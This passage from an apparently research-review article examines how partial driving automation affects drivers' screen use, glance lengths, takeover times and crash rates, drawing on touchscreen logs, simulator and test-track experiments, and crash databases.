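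Ebel and colleagues began with 30,158 sequences and kept 10,139, from 2,755 trips. They removed the most, 16,249, because a passenger was in the car and might have been touching the screen. They also removed sequences in which the car was standing still, the eye tracker lost the driver's gaze for too long, or the automation changed partway through. Of the sequences they kept, 8,655 came from manual driving, 770 from driving with ACC and 714 from driving with ACC and lane centering.

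Sequences from the same trip tend to resemble each other, because they share a driver, a route and the weather. Ebel and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects models, which give each trip its own baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the driver touched the map during a sequence, the model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + automation + speed + curve + trip

Here p is the chance that the sequence includes a touch on the map. The researchers estimate the number for each term from the data. For the map, the baseline is −2.86, and having both systems on adds 0.83. On a typical trip, on a straight road below 50 km/h, p is therefore about 5 percent in manual driving and 12 percent with both systems on, an odds ratio of e^0.83, or about 2.3. The researchers used a similar model for the logarithm of the mean glance duration, so its terms translate into percentage changes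 in duration.

Privacy rules kept Ebel and colleagues from knowing who was driving, so their models account for differences between trips but do not link trips made by the same person. If a few heavy users of the screen also used lane centering a lot, part of the estimated effect of automation could come from those drivers' habits. The drivers were also experts, with a special license for prototypes.

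### More maps and lists, but perhaps no more tasks

The table shows how automation and curves changed the odds that a sequence included each kind of screen element. A value of 1 means no change. The first two columns of numbers compare automation with manual driving, and the last compares curves with straight roads.

| Screen element | ACC alone | ACC and lane centering | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
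| Map | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| List, such as suggested destinations | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| App icon | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Tab | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Home bar, with music and climate controls | 1.4 | 1.2 (could be chance) | 1.00 (could be chance) |
| Ordinary button | 1.4 | 0.99 (could be chance) | 0.89 |

Automation had the largest effect on maps and lists. Ebel and colleagues think this is because these elements are visually complex, so drivers wait for easier moments to use them. The home bar stays in the same place on every screen, so drivers can use it without much searching.

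Ebel and colleagues' models are not enough to support their conclusion that drivers are more likely to take up touchscreen tasks with automation on. The models include only sequences in which the driver was already using the screen, not the time when the driver left it alone. A driver might use the screen four times an hour with or without automation, but scroll through a list of albums when the car steers and only press a button when she steers herself. The results would look the same as those in the table. The logs are therefore better evidence of which tasks drivers choose than of how often they start one.

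Longer sequences are also more likely to include any given element. The follow-up, *Multitasking while Driving* (2023), covers 31,378 sequences. Drivers in that study touched the screen about 17 percent more often per sequence with both systems on. A subsidiary of Mercedes-Benz funded the study.

### Longer glances at the screen

In the models, the typical mean glance at the screen lasts about 1.25 seconds in manual driving, 1.4 seconds with ACC and 1.5 seconds with both systems. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 7 meters in the extra quarter of a second with both systems. The ordinary average rose more, by 0.45 seconds, probably because a few very long glances pull it up.

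Long glances changed much more. Compared with manual driving, the odds that a sequence contained at least one glance longer than 2 seconds were 2.7 times as high with ACC alone and 3.6 times as high with both systems. In the fitted model, the share of sequences with such a glance rises from 28 percent in manual driving to just over half with ACC alone and 59 percent with both systems.

A sequence with more glances is more likely to include a long one, even if the driver's habits stay the same. If 5 percent of all glances are long, a sequence of 5 glances has a 23 percent chance of including one, and a sequence of 10 has a 40 percent chance. But a 17 percent increase in touches is too small to account for a doubling in the share of sequences with a long glance, so a larger proportion of the drivers' glances were probably long.

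In these data, ACC alone accounts for most of the increase, and the further increase from adding lane centering is barely significant (p = 0.0495). In the Leeds and Volvo studies, by contrast, drivers became much busier only once the car also steered. The follow-up, *Multitasking while Driving*, is closer to those studies. The odds of a long glance were 1.6 times as high with ACC and 3.6 times as high with both systems, and the mean glance was 36 percent longer with both. The estimate for both systems together is therefore more stable than the estimate for ACC alone.

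Other studies have found weaker effects. Noble and colleagues (2021) found that drivers looked away from the road longer and more often with both systems on, but found no significant change in the mean length of off-road glances. Ebel and colleagues point out that they had more data and counted only glances at the screen during a task, while other teams also counted glances that may have been part of driving, such as mirror checks. If mirror checks stay equally brief with automation on, including them in the average makes any change in the length of screen glances look smaller. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), also describes the literature as mixed.

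### Automation compared with speed and curves

Ebel and colleagues report that automation affected drivers' behavior more than speed or road curvature did. Their results for long glances show this clearly. On a straight road below 50 km/h, turning on both systems multiplied the odds of a long glance by 2.7. In manual driving, traveling above 100 km/h rather than below 50 km/h divided the odds by 1.7, and a curve at low speed divided them by about 1.6.

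The ranking does not hold for every action. The odds of pressing an ordinary button depended more on speed and curves than on whether both systems were on. In the follow-up, drivers touched the screen about 16 percent less per sequence in curves, which almost exactly offset the increase when both systems were on.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined a curve. They called a sequence curved if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 50 degrees at any point, or more than 5 degrees on average. This groups gentle bends with hairpins, and hairpins alone would probably have had a larger effect. The models also leave out traffic, which made drivers in the Leeds simulator watch the road more.

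The combined effect of automation and curves is more informative than the ranking. The next table gives the share of sequences at speeds above 100 km/h that include a long glance, calculated from Ebel and colleagues' published coefficients.

| | Straight road | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 25% | 9% |
| ACC alone | 54% | 26% |
| ACC and lane centering | 52% | 65% |

Drivers who were steering, with or without ACC, made far fewer long glances in fast curves than on straight roads, but drivers whose car was steering did not. The percentages are uncertain because some combinations of conditions had only 30 to 50 sequences, and the rise from 52 to 65 percent may be due to chance. In fast curves, however, the difference between ACC alone and ACC with steering assistance is statistically significant, and the mean glance was 47 percent longer with steering assistance.

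Ebel and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers understand what each system does. ACC does not help with a curve, so drivers who use it alone go back to watching the road. With lane centering, a curve no longer adds to the driver's work. But the driver may still have to step in, as with the early Volvo software, whose automatic steering sometimes dropped out in curves. The drivers in Ebel and colleagues' study seem to have adjusted their glances to how much work they had to do themselves, which is a poor guide to when the system might fail.

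### Pausing for a hazard

In a pilot study, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined how drivers using partial automation handle a secondary task when a hazard appears. According to Ebel and colleagues' summary, drivers tended to pause the task if the hazard was urgent. If it was less urgent, they continued the task but switched more often between it and the road.

This is reasonable as long as drivers judge the urgency correctly. A car ahead that slows gently may need only an extra look. If it then brakes hard, a driver who has paused the task will see it at once. A driver who is still switching between the road and the screen may be looking at the screen, and depends on short glances to notice the braking in time.

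How a driver switches between driving and a secondary task also depends partly on the driver's abilities, as well as on the road. Lin, Xu and Zhang (2020), in *The Role of Attentional Networks in Secondary Task Engagement*, found that people who were more efficient at directing their attention to a particular place did fewer items in a row before switching and were slower at the secondary task.

### Starting and stopping before a known takeover

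Drivers who know exactly when the automation will end should find it easiest to plan. In *Secondary task engagement and disengagement in the context of highly automated driving*, Wandtner and colleagues (2018) had 20 participants drive a simulator with Level 3 automation. Only one of two groups had a display that showed where the automation would be available on the road ahead. The experimenters occasionally offered a texting task, sometimes shortly before a takeover, and drivers could accept or refuse it.

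Drivers accepted more tasks with the automation on than when driving manually. Drivers with the preview refused more tasks just before a takeover and took over more safely. But drivers who had already started texting tended to continue, even while taking over.

The preview therefore helped drivers decide when to start a task, but was much less help in deciding when to stop. A driver who has typed half a sentence may want to finish it, and each further word seems to take hardly any time. The experiment had only 20 people in two groups, so it shows the pattern roughly at best. Level 3 drivers are also allowed to text, whereas a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car and is in a harder position, because no display can announce a failure that the system has not detected.

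The value of the task to the driver also matters. North Carolina State University's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bai and Feng used conversational prompts to bring drivers' attention back to the road. The prompts helped when drivers did a secondary task voluntarily, but had little effect when the task was demanding and came with a reward. They may also have little effect on a driver who is waiting for news from a hospital.

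### Glances around the end of Autopilot

Morando and colleagues (2021) examined drivers' glances on real highways before and after they switched off Tesla's Autopilot. This comparison has an advantage over the touchscreen logs because the two kinds of driving are close together in time, so the driver is the same and the road is usually similar. As Ebel and colleagues report, off-road glances of all kinds tended to be longer with Autopilot on. The difference was greatest for glances downward and at the center of the dashboard, where drivers look at phones and screens. The mean glance was 0.3 seconds longer, and the proportion of glances over 2 seconds was 425 percent higher.

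An increase of 425 percent means that the proportion of long glances was more than five times as high. If 4 percent of glances were long in manual driving, 21 percent would be long with Autopilot. Ebel and colleagues compare this with an increase of 263 percent in their own data, but their figure is the increase in the odds that a whole sequence contains a long glance. The share of sequences with a long glance only roughly doubled, from 28 to 59 percent. Both studies found that long glances become more common, but their results on the size of the increase agree less closely than the two percentages suggest.

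Drivers also choose when to switch Autopilot off. If they do so because an exit or a difficult merge is coming up, they have a reason to watch the road more closely afterwards, and the comparison will exaggerate the effect of the automation. But these drivers also knew they were about to take over, so long glances shortly before they did would be another sign that people do not always stop a task before they need to watch the road.

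### Do drivers adapt well enough?

The case for trusting drivers starts from the fact that they have less to do, so they can be expected to behave differently than when they are steering. They also avoid using the map in curves and pause a task when a hazard is urgent. A little distraction may even help them stay awake. *Boring and Demanding*, an experiment on partially automated driving, concludes that infrequent, intermittent breaks with a secondary task may reduce the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a long period of monitoring.

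Ebel and colleagues argue that if drivers kept the driving about equally safe in all conditions, regulators should not apply one fixed limit on glances, like the one in NHTSA's guidelines, to every level of automation. The argument is valid, but they cannot support its premise with their data, because they recorded how drivers behaved and not how safe the driving was.

The main reply is that drivers adapt to hazards they can foresee, but the automation can fail where they foresee none. Mueller and colleagues list cars that drift out of the lane, miss an object ahead or suddenly stop assisting, and argue that drivers therefore cannot safely do secondary tasks. For example, the Mustang Mach-E has difficulty with stationary vehicles when it is travelling above 65 mph. This problem can arise on a straight road with little traffic, where a driver who adapts to demand will look away longest.

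As an invented example, suppose a driver has to step in 100 times over several years, 60 times at places that look difficult, such as roadworks, and 40 times on quiet roads with no warning. If she looks away 30 percent of the time everywhere, she will be looking away in 30 of the 100 cases. If she adapts by looking away only 5 percent of the time at the difficult places, the total falls to 15, with 3 cases at the difficult places and 12 on quiet roads. Adapting halves the number of times she is looking away when she has to step in, but 12 of the remaining 15 cases are failures she could not foresee.

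In a simulator experiment with Level 2 automation, He, DeGuzman and Donmez gave half of the drivers a self-paced visual-manual task. Those drivers spent less time than the others looking at cues to upcoming events, and were less likely to prepare for them, for example by holding a finger over the button to turn off the automation. Experienced drivers prepared more often than novices, although they looked at the cues about as much. Drivers can only postpone a task because of a slowing truck if they have seen the truck, so the task itself makes it harder for them to judge when to do it.

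Drivers can learn to foresee more failures over time, at least on familiar roads. An owner who knows that the steering drops out at a certain exit, for example, can put the phone down before reaching it. The only protection against failures they can't foresee is to keep every glance short, even on easy roads. The drivers in the Mercedes-Benz and Tesla studies took longer glances instead. Many Super Cruise and Autopilot users also told Mueller and colleagues that they could do secondary tasks better with the system on, which gives them little reason to keep their glances short.

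The evidence therefore favors the reply, though it comes from how drivers use their eyes, not how often they are caught unprepared. Touchscreen logs could help fill this gap. Ebel and colleagues removed 661 sequences in which the automation changed while the driver was using the screen, because these sequences could not be assigned to one mode. In some of them, the automation may have switched off after losing the lane markings. Those cases would show how long a driver in the middle of a task takes to look up when the car stops steering.

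## Takeover and hazard detection after a secondary task

Few recordings capture real drivers at the moment the automation fails, so researchers stage such failures in simulators and on test tracks. Their experiments show fairly well how much a secondary task delays drivers who get a warning, but they show much less about failures without warning, which are the main danger at Level 2.

### The standard experiment

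A typical takeover experiment goes as follows:

1. The car drives itself for a while, with the participant's hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals.
2. The experimenter gives the participant a secondary task, such as reading, texting or answering questions aloud.
3. A sound, light or vibration tells the participant to take over (a takeover request), or a hazard appears without any request. Two crashed cars may be blocking the lane, for example.
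4. The researchers time how long the participant takes to look up, put a hand on the wheel, and brake or steer.
5. They note whether the car hits anything, and sometimes how harshly the participant braked or swerved.

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first brakes or steers. The time budget is the time the driver has before the car hits the obstacle or reaches the limit of its automation.

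Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. They found that researchers disagree about what counts as taking over. Gold and colleagues (2013) counted a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10 percent press of the brake pedal, and many later researchers used the same thresholds. Zeeb and colleagues (2015) instead looked for a sudden acceleration of the steering wheel. The two definitions could therefore give different takeover times for the same movement.

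### Takeovers with and without a warning

Most takeover studies imitate Level 3 and give the driver a request to take over, which a Level 2 driver often does not get. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) distinguish two situations in which the driver gets no warning. The system may break down, or it may work as designed but encounter something it cannot handle, such as an object its sensors do not recognize. They use the term "silent failure" only for the first.

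Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, but only 62 came from Level 2 driving and only 34 from situations without a takeover request. In experiments that directly compared driving with and without a request, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with one. Across all the studies, drivers took 2.75 seconds on average with a request and 2.40 seconds without one. This comparison is misleading because the studies without a request mostly involved Level 2 driving, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road and less often had a secondary task.

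Average takeover times also exclude drivers who never respond. If nine drivers brake after 2 seconds and the tenth hits the obstacle without responding, the average is still 2 seconds. This matters most when the car gives no warning, because drivers are then most likely to do nothing.

Some findings should apply to Level 2. A driver needs about as long to put down a phone and reach for the wheel whether prompted by a chime or a stopped truck. The total takeover time does not apply, because a driver without a warning must first look up and see that something is wrong.

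### What delays a warned driver

The table gives the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with nothing in the hand, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s |
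| Larger time budget | +1.35 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

Holding a device delays takeover far more than doing a visual task on a fixed screen. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover request. A driver reading a mounted screen only has to look up and reach for the wheel, while one holding a tablet must also find somewhere to put it.

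The estimated delay of 1.33 seconds may be too high for emergencies. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 average takeover times, adjusting for urgency, the type of request and other differences between studies. In this model, holding a device multiplies the takeover time by about 1.26 (e^0.231). This raises the average in an urgent situation from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, a delay of 0.56 seconds. When urgency is low, the same multiplier adds about 0.9 seconds. Each direct comparison uses between 4 and 17 studies, so it is safer to assume a delay of between half a second and 1.3 seconds than to rely on either figure alone.

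Tasks that occupied the ears or the mind had no clear effect on takeover time in the model. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, also sorts tasks by their demands on the eyes, ears, hands and mind. Sorting tasks this way is useful because a single activity can make several demands. For example, typing a reply to an upsetting message occupies the eyes, hands and mind, and the driver can free the hands much sooner than the mind.

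### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, gives average takeover times for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers with a 7-second budget can respond in less than 3 seconds, since drivers with shorter budgets do so. In one study with a 60-second countdown, people took almost 20 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on manual driving between how fast a driver can respond and how fast the driver has reason to. They cite Gold and colleagues, who observed that drivers with enough time first check the situation, for instance by looking in the mirrors. In several experiments, including Gold and colleagues',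 drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A slow takeover can be a careful one, so a short average takeover time is a poor goal for designers. One review considered less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. A Level 2 driver may have 3 seconds to respond to an obstacle that the car has not recognized.

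Practice makes published takeover times shorter than drivers would manage in their first real emergency. People responded a full second faster on their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. An owner may use the automation for months before the first urgent takeover, without ever having practised one. Simulators may instead lengthen takeover times, because participants cannot get hurt and so may respond less urgently. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car.

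### What a short delay costs at 70 mph

At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 meters a second. Suppose it is approaching a stationary truck, and an undistracted driver would start braking at the last point from which the car can still stop. If the car brakes as hard as in the NTSB's calculation of stopping distance, that point is about 57 meters from the truck. A distracted driver brakes equally hard but starts later. The speed at which the car then hits the truck is

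v = √(2 × a × d)

where a is the deceleration, about 8.6 meters per second squared, and d is the distance the car covers during the delay.

| Source of the delay | Delay | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task with nothing in the hand | 0.29 s | 9 m | 28 mph |
| Device in the hand, urgent situation (model) | 0.56 s | 18 m | 39 mph |
| First takeover instead of second | 1.00 s | 31 m | 52 mph |
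| Device in the hand (direct comparisons) | 1.33 s | 42 m | 60 mph |

The smallest delay in the table turns a near miss into a 28 mph crash, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while still going fast and loses much of its speed in the last few meters. If the undistracted driver would have stopped with 50 meters to spare, none of these delays would cause a crash. Distraction therefore causes harm in the minority of situations where the driver has almost no margin.

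### Why a fast response may be a bad one

A driver who looks up from a phone must work out which lanes are free, how quickly the car behind is approaching and whether the vehicle ahead is moving. This takes much more thought than reaching for the wheel, so a short takeover time does not show that the driver has understood the traffic. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel after 1.2 seconds and swerves into a car in the next lane would have a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror first and brakes smoothly after 2.5 seconds.

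Takeover time also ends before the driver has finished responding. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* points out that it leaves out the time needed to carry out the braking, and proposes a "time to control" that includes it. Steering also takes time to complete. In laboratory studies, drivers often respond to a silent failure within 1 or 2 seconds if they obviously need to steer, but their steering can take considerably longer to settle.

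It is less clear how long this poorer control lasts outside the laboratory. Simulator studies have found that people drive less steadily, respond later and swerve more sharply after a period of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, looked for the same effects on a test track, where 17 drivers took over before a roadworks zone, and found only minor ones. The use of a real car may explain part of the difference, but the timing of the takeover prompt relative to the hazard is more likely to explain it. A driver who takes over before the roadworks come into view has time to settle down before responding to them.

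### Failures without a warning

A few experiments have tested Level 2 failures directly. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) staged a silent failure in which the car began to drift out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane line. At 70 mph, a car travels about 150 meters in the extra 4.8 seconds. This delay is much longer than any that Zhang and colleagues found for a secondary task, but the two are not directly comparable because a drifting car leaves drivers more time to respond than a stopped truck does.

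Knowing when the automation is likely to fail also helps drivers. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, reports on 16 drivers trained to recognize situations in which the automation would fail. Before these predictable failures, they changed how they watched the road and put their hands on the wheel sooner. They also took over sooner than at unpredictable failures.

There is less direct evidence on secondary tasks during silent failures, although researchers have reported slower reactions when drivers had an extra task. *Effect of NDRTs on driver behaviour patterns during silent automation failures* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks) also examines how drivers divided their attention between the road and the automation status display. It suggests that driver monitoring systems could use drivers' glances at the two to prompt them to step in.

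Drivers may respond late even without a secondary task. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 people in the Leeds simulator on a city street with a 30 mph limit. Each person drove manually and with hands-off automation, by day and after dark. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect hazards. Drivers looked at the hazards about equally early in both modes, and in one of the six scenarios they looked earlier with the automation on, but they braked or steered later when using it. The table gives the average time of their first braking or steering in seconds, where zero is the moment the hazard became real, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road.

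| Hazard | Manual | Hands-off Level 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | −1.64 | −0.59 | 1.05 |

When driving manually, people often acted before a pedestrian stepped out or a car turned. With the automation on, they were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the road and then stopped. In the fitted model, a typical driver after dark had a 42 percent chance of braking or steering for such a pedestrian on the right when driving manually, and a 5 percent chance with the automation on.

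Part of the delay may come from how Lee and colleagues measured a response. They counted any turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees, and people driving manually make such movements anyway. Hands and feet already on the controls also have less distance to travel. Still, drivers who see the hazard in time but act slowly present a different problem from drivers who are looking at a phone.

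The experiment probably understates this problem, because an event occurred about once a minute, which would keep drivers alert. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Overall, the drivers did about equally well with Level 2 automation and in manual driving, but their performance declined more over time with the automation on.

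### Crashing into an obstacle in plain view

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers would avoid a crash if they were watching the road and knew the system's limits. Across three experiments on a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation, supervised a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and steered almost perfectly for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, which left about 3 seconds before impact. Drivers could also glimpse the obstacle from a bend some seconds earlier.

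In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions and no attention reminders. They were not allowed to use their phones, yet 11 looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too long. Sixteen read a manual on the car's limits, and the other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

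| Preparation and reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual; eyes only | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training; eyes only | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; eyes only | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training; eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; eyes and hands | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle. Seven of the nine who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel. In their closer analysis of the same drivers, Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 were looking at the road throughout the last 2 seconds. None of those who crashed braked, and about half never steered. The drivers in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes did not brake either.

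Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite what they had learned beforehand. Afterwards, 46 drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, including all 21 who crashed. The 26 drivers with low trust all avoided the obstacle. They typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 meters at 70 km/h. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle without braking may attribute the crash to trust.

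Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how expecting the car to brake could delay the response of a driver who is watching the road. An obstacle fills more of the driver's view as the car approaches it. A manual driver brakes as soon as the obstacle appears to grow faster than expected, but someone who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this growth before deciding that something is wrong. They cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed silently as the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

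### What watching the road can and cannot prevent

Attention still appears to matter, despite the 28 percent figure. Among the 60 trained drivers, 6 of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Most of the drivers who crashed had also watched the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. So although they were looking at the obstacle at the end, some may have looked too late to understand what was happening.

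The evidence about keeping hands on the wheel is less decisive than Victor and colleagues' summary suggests. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with the hands-on rule and 7 of 30 without it. With groups this small, the rule could have prevented a moderate share of crashes or caused some. Keeping their hands on the wheel clearly helped the drivers in Hussain and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible, because a driver holding the wheel can feel the car drift and correct it almost by reflex, whereas avoiding an obstacle requires the driver to decide that the car won't avoid it.

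The share of crashes could be higher or lower on real roads than in the experiment. The participants knew they were being tested, with staff in the car, and a few said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. This would make them more passive than on a highway. But they had used the automation for only half an hour, and an owner may come to expect even more of it.

Delays from a secondary task and from misplaced trust can also add up, because a driver who looks up late from a phone may still wait for the car to act. A camera that gets the driver to look back at the road shortens only the first delay, since the driver must also expect to have to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers might steer more and trust the system less if it kept to its lane less precisely, though this would also make the automation less useful.

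Warning the driver in time would be simpler, but a Level 2 car cannot warn of a garbage bag it has not recognized. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) used a similar swerving car, issued takeover requests 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle, and concluded that earlier requests allow safer responses. However, their system was meant to take full responsibility for the driving until it asked for help.

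## Crash records: whether the added distraction shows up as harm

Experiments with staged failures show that busy or overly trusting drivers respond late, but not how often late responses lead to crashes on ordinary roads. Partial automation may also prevent crashes by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Crash records should reflect the net effect, but they rarely show whether the automation was on and do not reliably show what the driver was doing.

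### The risk of a glance in an ordinary car

A driver whose eyes leave the road for two seconds is twice as likely to have a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). Visual-manual tasks are especially risky because they cause such glances. Such risk estimates come from naturalistic studies of mostly manual driving, in which researchers compare what drivers did just before crashes and near-crashes with what they did the rest of the time.

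The doubling may not apply when the car steers itself, because the automation corrects most of the small errors that build up during a glance. A glance could then add little risk for most of a drive, but a great deal in the rare moments when the driver has to intervene.

### Nissans and BMWs with and without the system

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared differently equipped cars of the same models: 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues, some with ProPILOT Assist, and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, some with a similar system called Driving Assistant Plus. She used police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022 and estimated the miles driven from odometer readings and insurance records. Her statistical models adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender, and, for the BMWs and Minis, also for car model and two advanced headlight features.

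She counted only crashes that the automation could plausibly prevent, in which the car hit another from behind or left its lane unintentionally. The table gives the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by the rate of cars that had only the matching crash avoidance feature (automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention), with 95 percent confidence intervals. A value below 1 means a lower crash rate with partial automation.

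| | Limited-access roads | Roads with speed limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways than Nissans without it. But they also crashed less on slow local roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. Cicchino therefore doubts that the automation caused the difference. Better headlights are another possible cause, since the gap in highway lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark, at 43 percent. IIHS (2024) notes that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist more often had headlights rated acceptable instead of poor. Acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night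 by about 15 percent compared with poor ones, so they probably explain only part of the gap.

The comparison with local roads is informative but not decisive, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on highways. If buyers of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on highways, they would have fewer crashes on local roads because they drove there less. The highway benefit could then be real, and even larger than it looks.

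If the ratio on local roads instead measures every difference between the cars and drivers except the automation, dividing 0.74 by 0.57 gives 1.30, which would mean that the automation increased rear-end crashes on highways by 30 percent. A rough confidence interval for that estimate runs from 17 percent fewer crashes to twice as many, so the Nissan results are compatible with a benefit, no effect or harm. The Nissans did have lower crash rates, and Cicchino had no headlight ratings for individual cars, so the NTSB overstates the results when it cites the study as finding no lower rates after controlling for headlight ratings.

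She also knew whether a car had the system but not whether it was on. In the Volvo trial, drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the software version. If BMW drivers used their system for 15 percent of highway miles, a system that halved crashes while it was on would reduce the total by about 7 percent, and one that doubled them would increase it by 15 percent. Both results lie within the BMW confidence interval.

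### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute studied the same models in 2021 using insurance claims. Nissans with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further.

For BMWs, the reduction was 13 percent with the crash avoidance features and 25 percent when the car also had ACC. Adding lane centering made no difference. Cicchino found that BMWs with ACC also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds on some models, so the larger reduction may not be due to ACC. For this reason, she left rear-end crashes out of her BMW analysis.

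Insurance claims are an insensitive test of highway automation because many come from minor low-speed collisions. According to Cicchino, only 6 percent of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates, and the share among claims is even smaller. Leslie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by counting only these types of crashes on limited-access highways. They found no meaningful difference between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

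IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in 2024 that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The institute held the same view in 2026. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, IIHS senior vice president Jessica Jermakian says that the institute sees no benefit from ACC and lane centering, and that drivers are more likely to do secondary tasks when using them. This view fits what researchers have demonstrated, but the cars in Cicchino's study are old, and newer systems may perform differently.

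### The federal database of Level 2 crashes

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. The NTSB found that no other carmaker had reported more than 99, and nine had reported fewer than 10. Tesla owners probably drive more miles with automation than other drivers, but the NTSB considers the disparity too large to be explained by differences between the systems. A carmaker has to report only the crashes it knows about, and Tesla's cars automatically send it crash data over a wireless connection (telematics), which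 was the source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and Ford learned of one of its two fatal 2024 BlueCruise crashes from an online forum.

The NTSB's percentages allow a rough correction. Among incidents that carmakers learned about without telematics, such as through complaints, Tesla's share falls to a little over half. The true share is probably between that and the uncorrected figure, since Tesla would have heard about some of its telematics cases anyway.

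Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, because carmakers do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them. A letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026) asks the agency to collect these figures and quotes its statement that it has not adjusted the crash data for exposure, such as miles traveled. By then, the agency was already moving toward lighter reporting. A notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation describes NHTSA's request to continue the collection for three more years with simpler requirements.

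### Phones that police do not record

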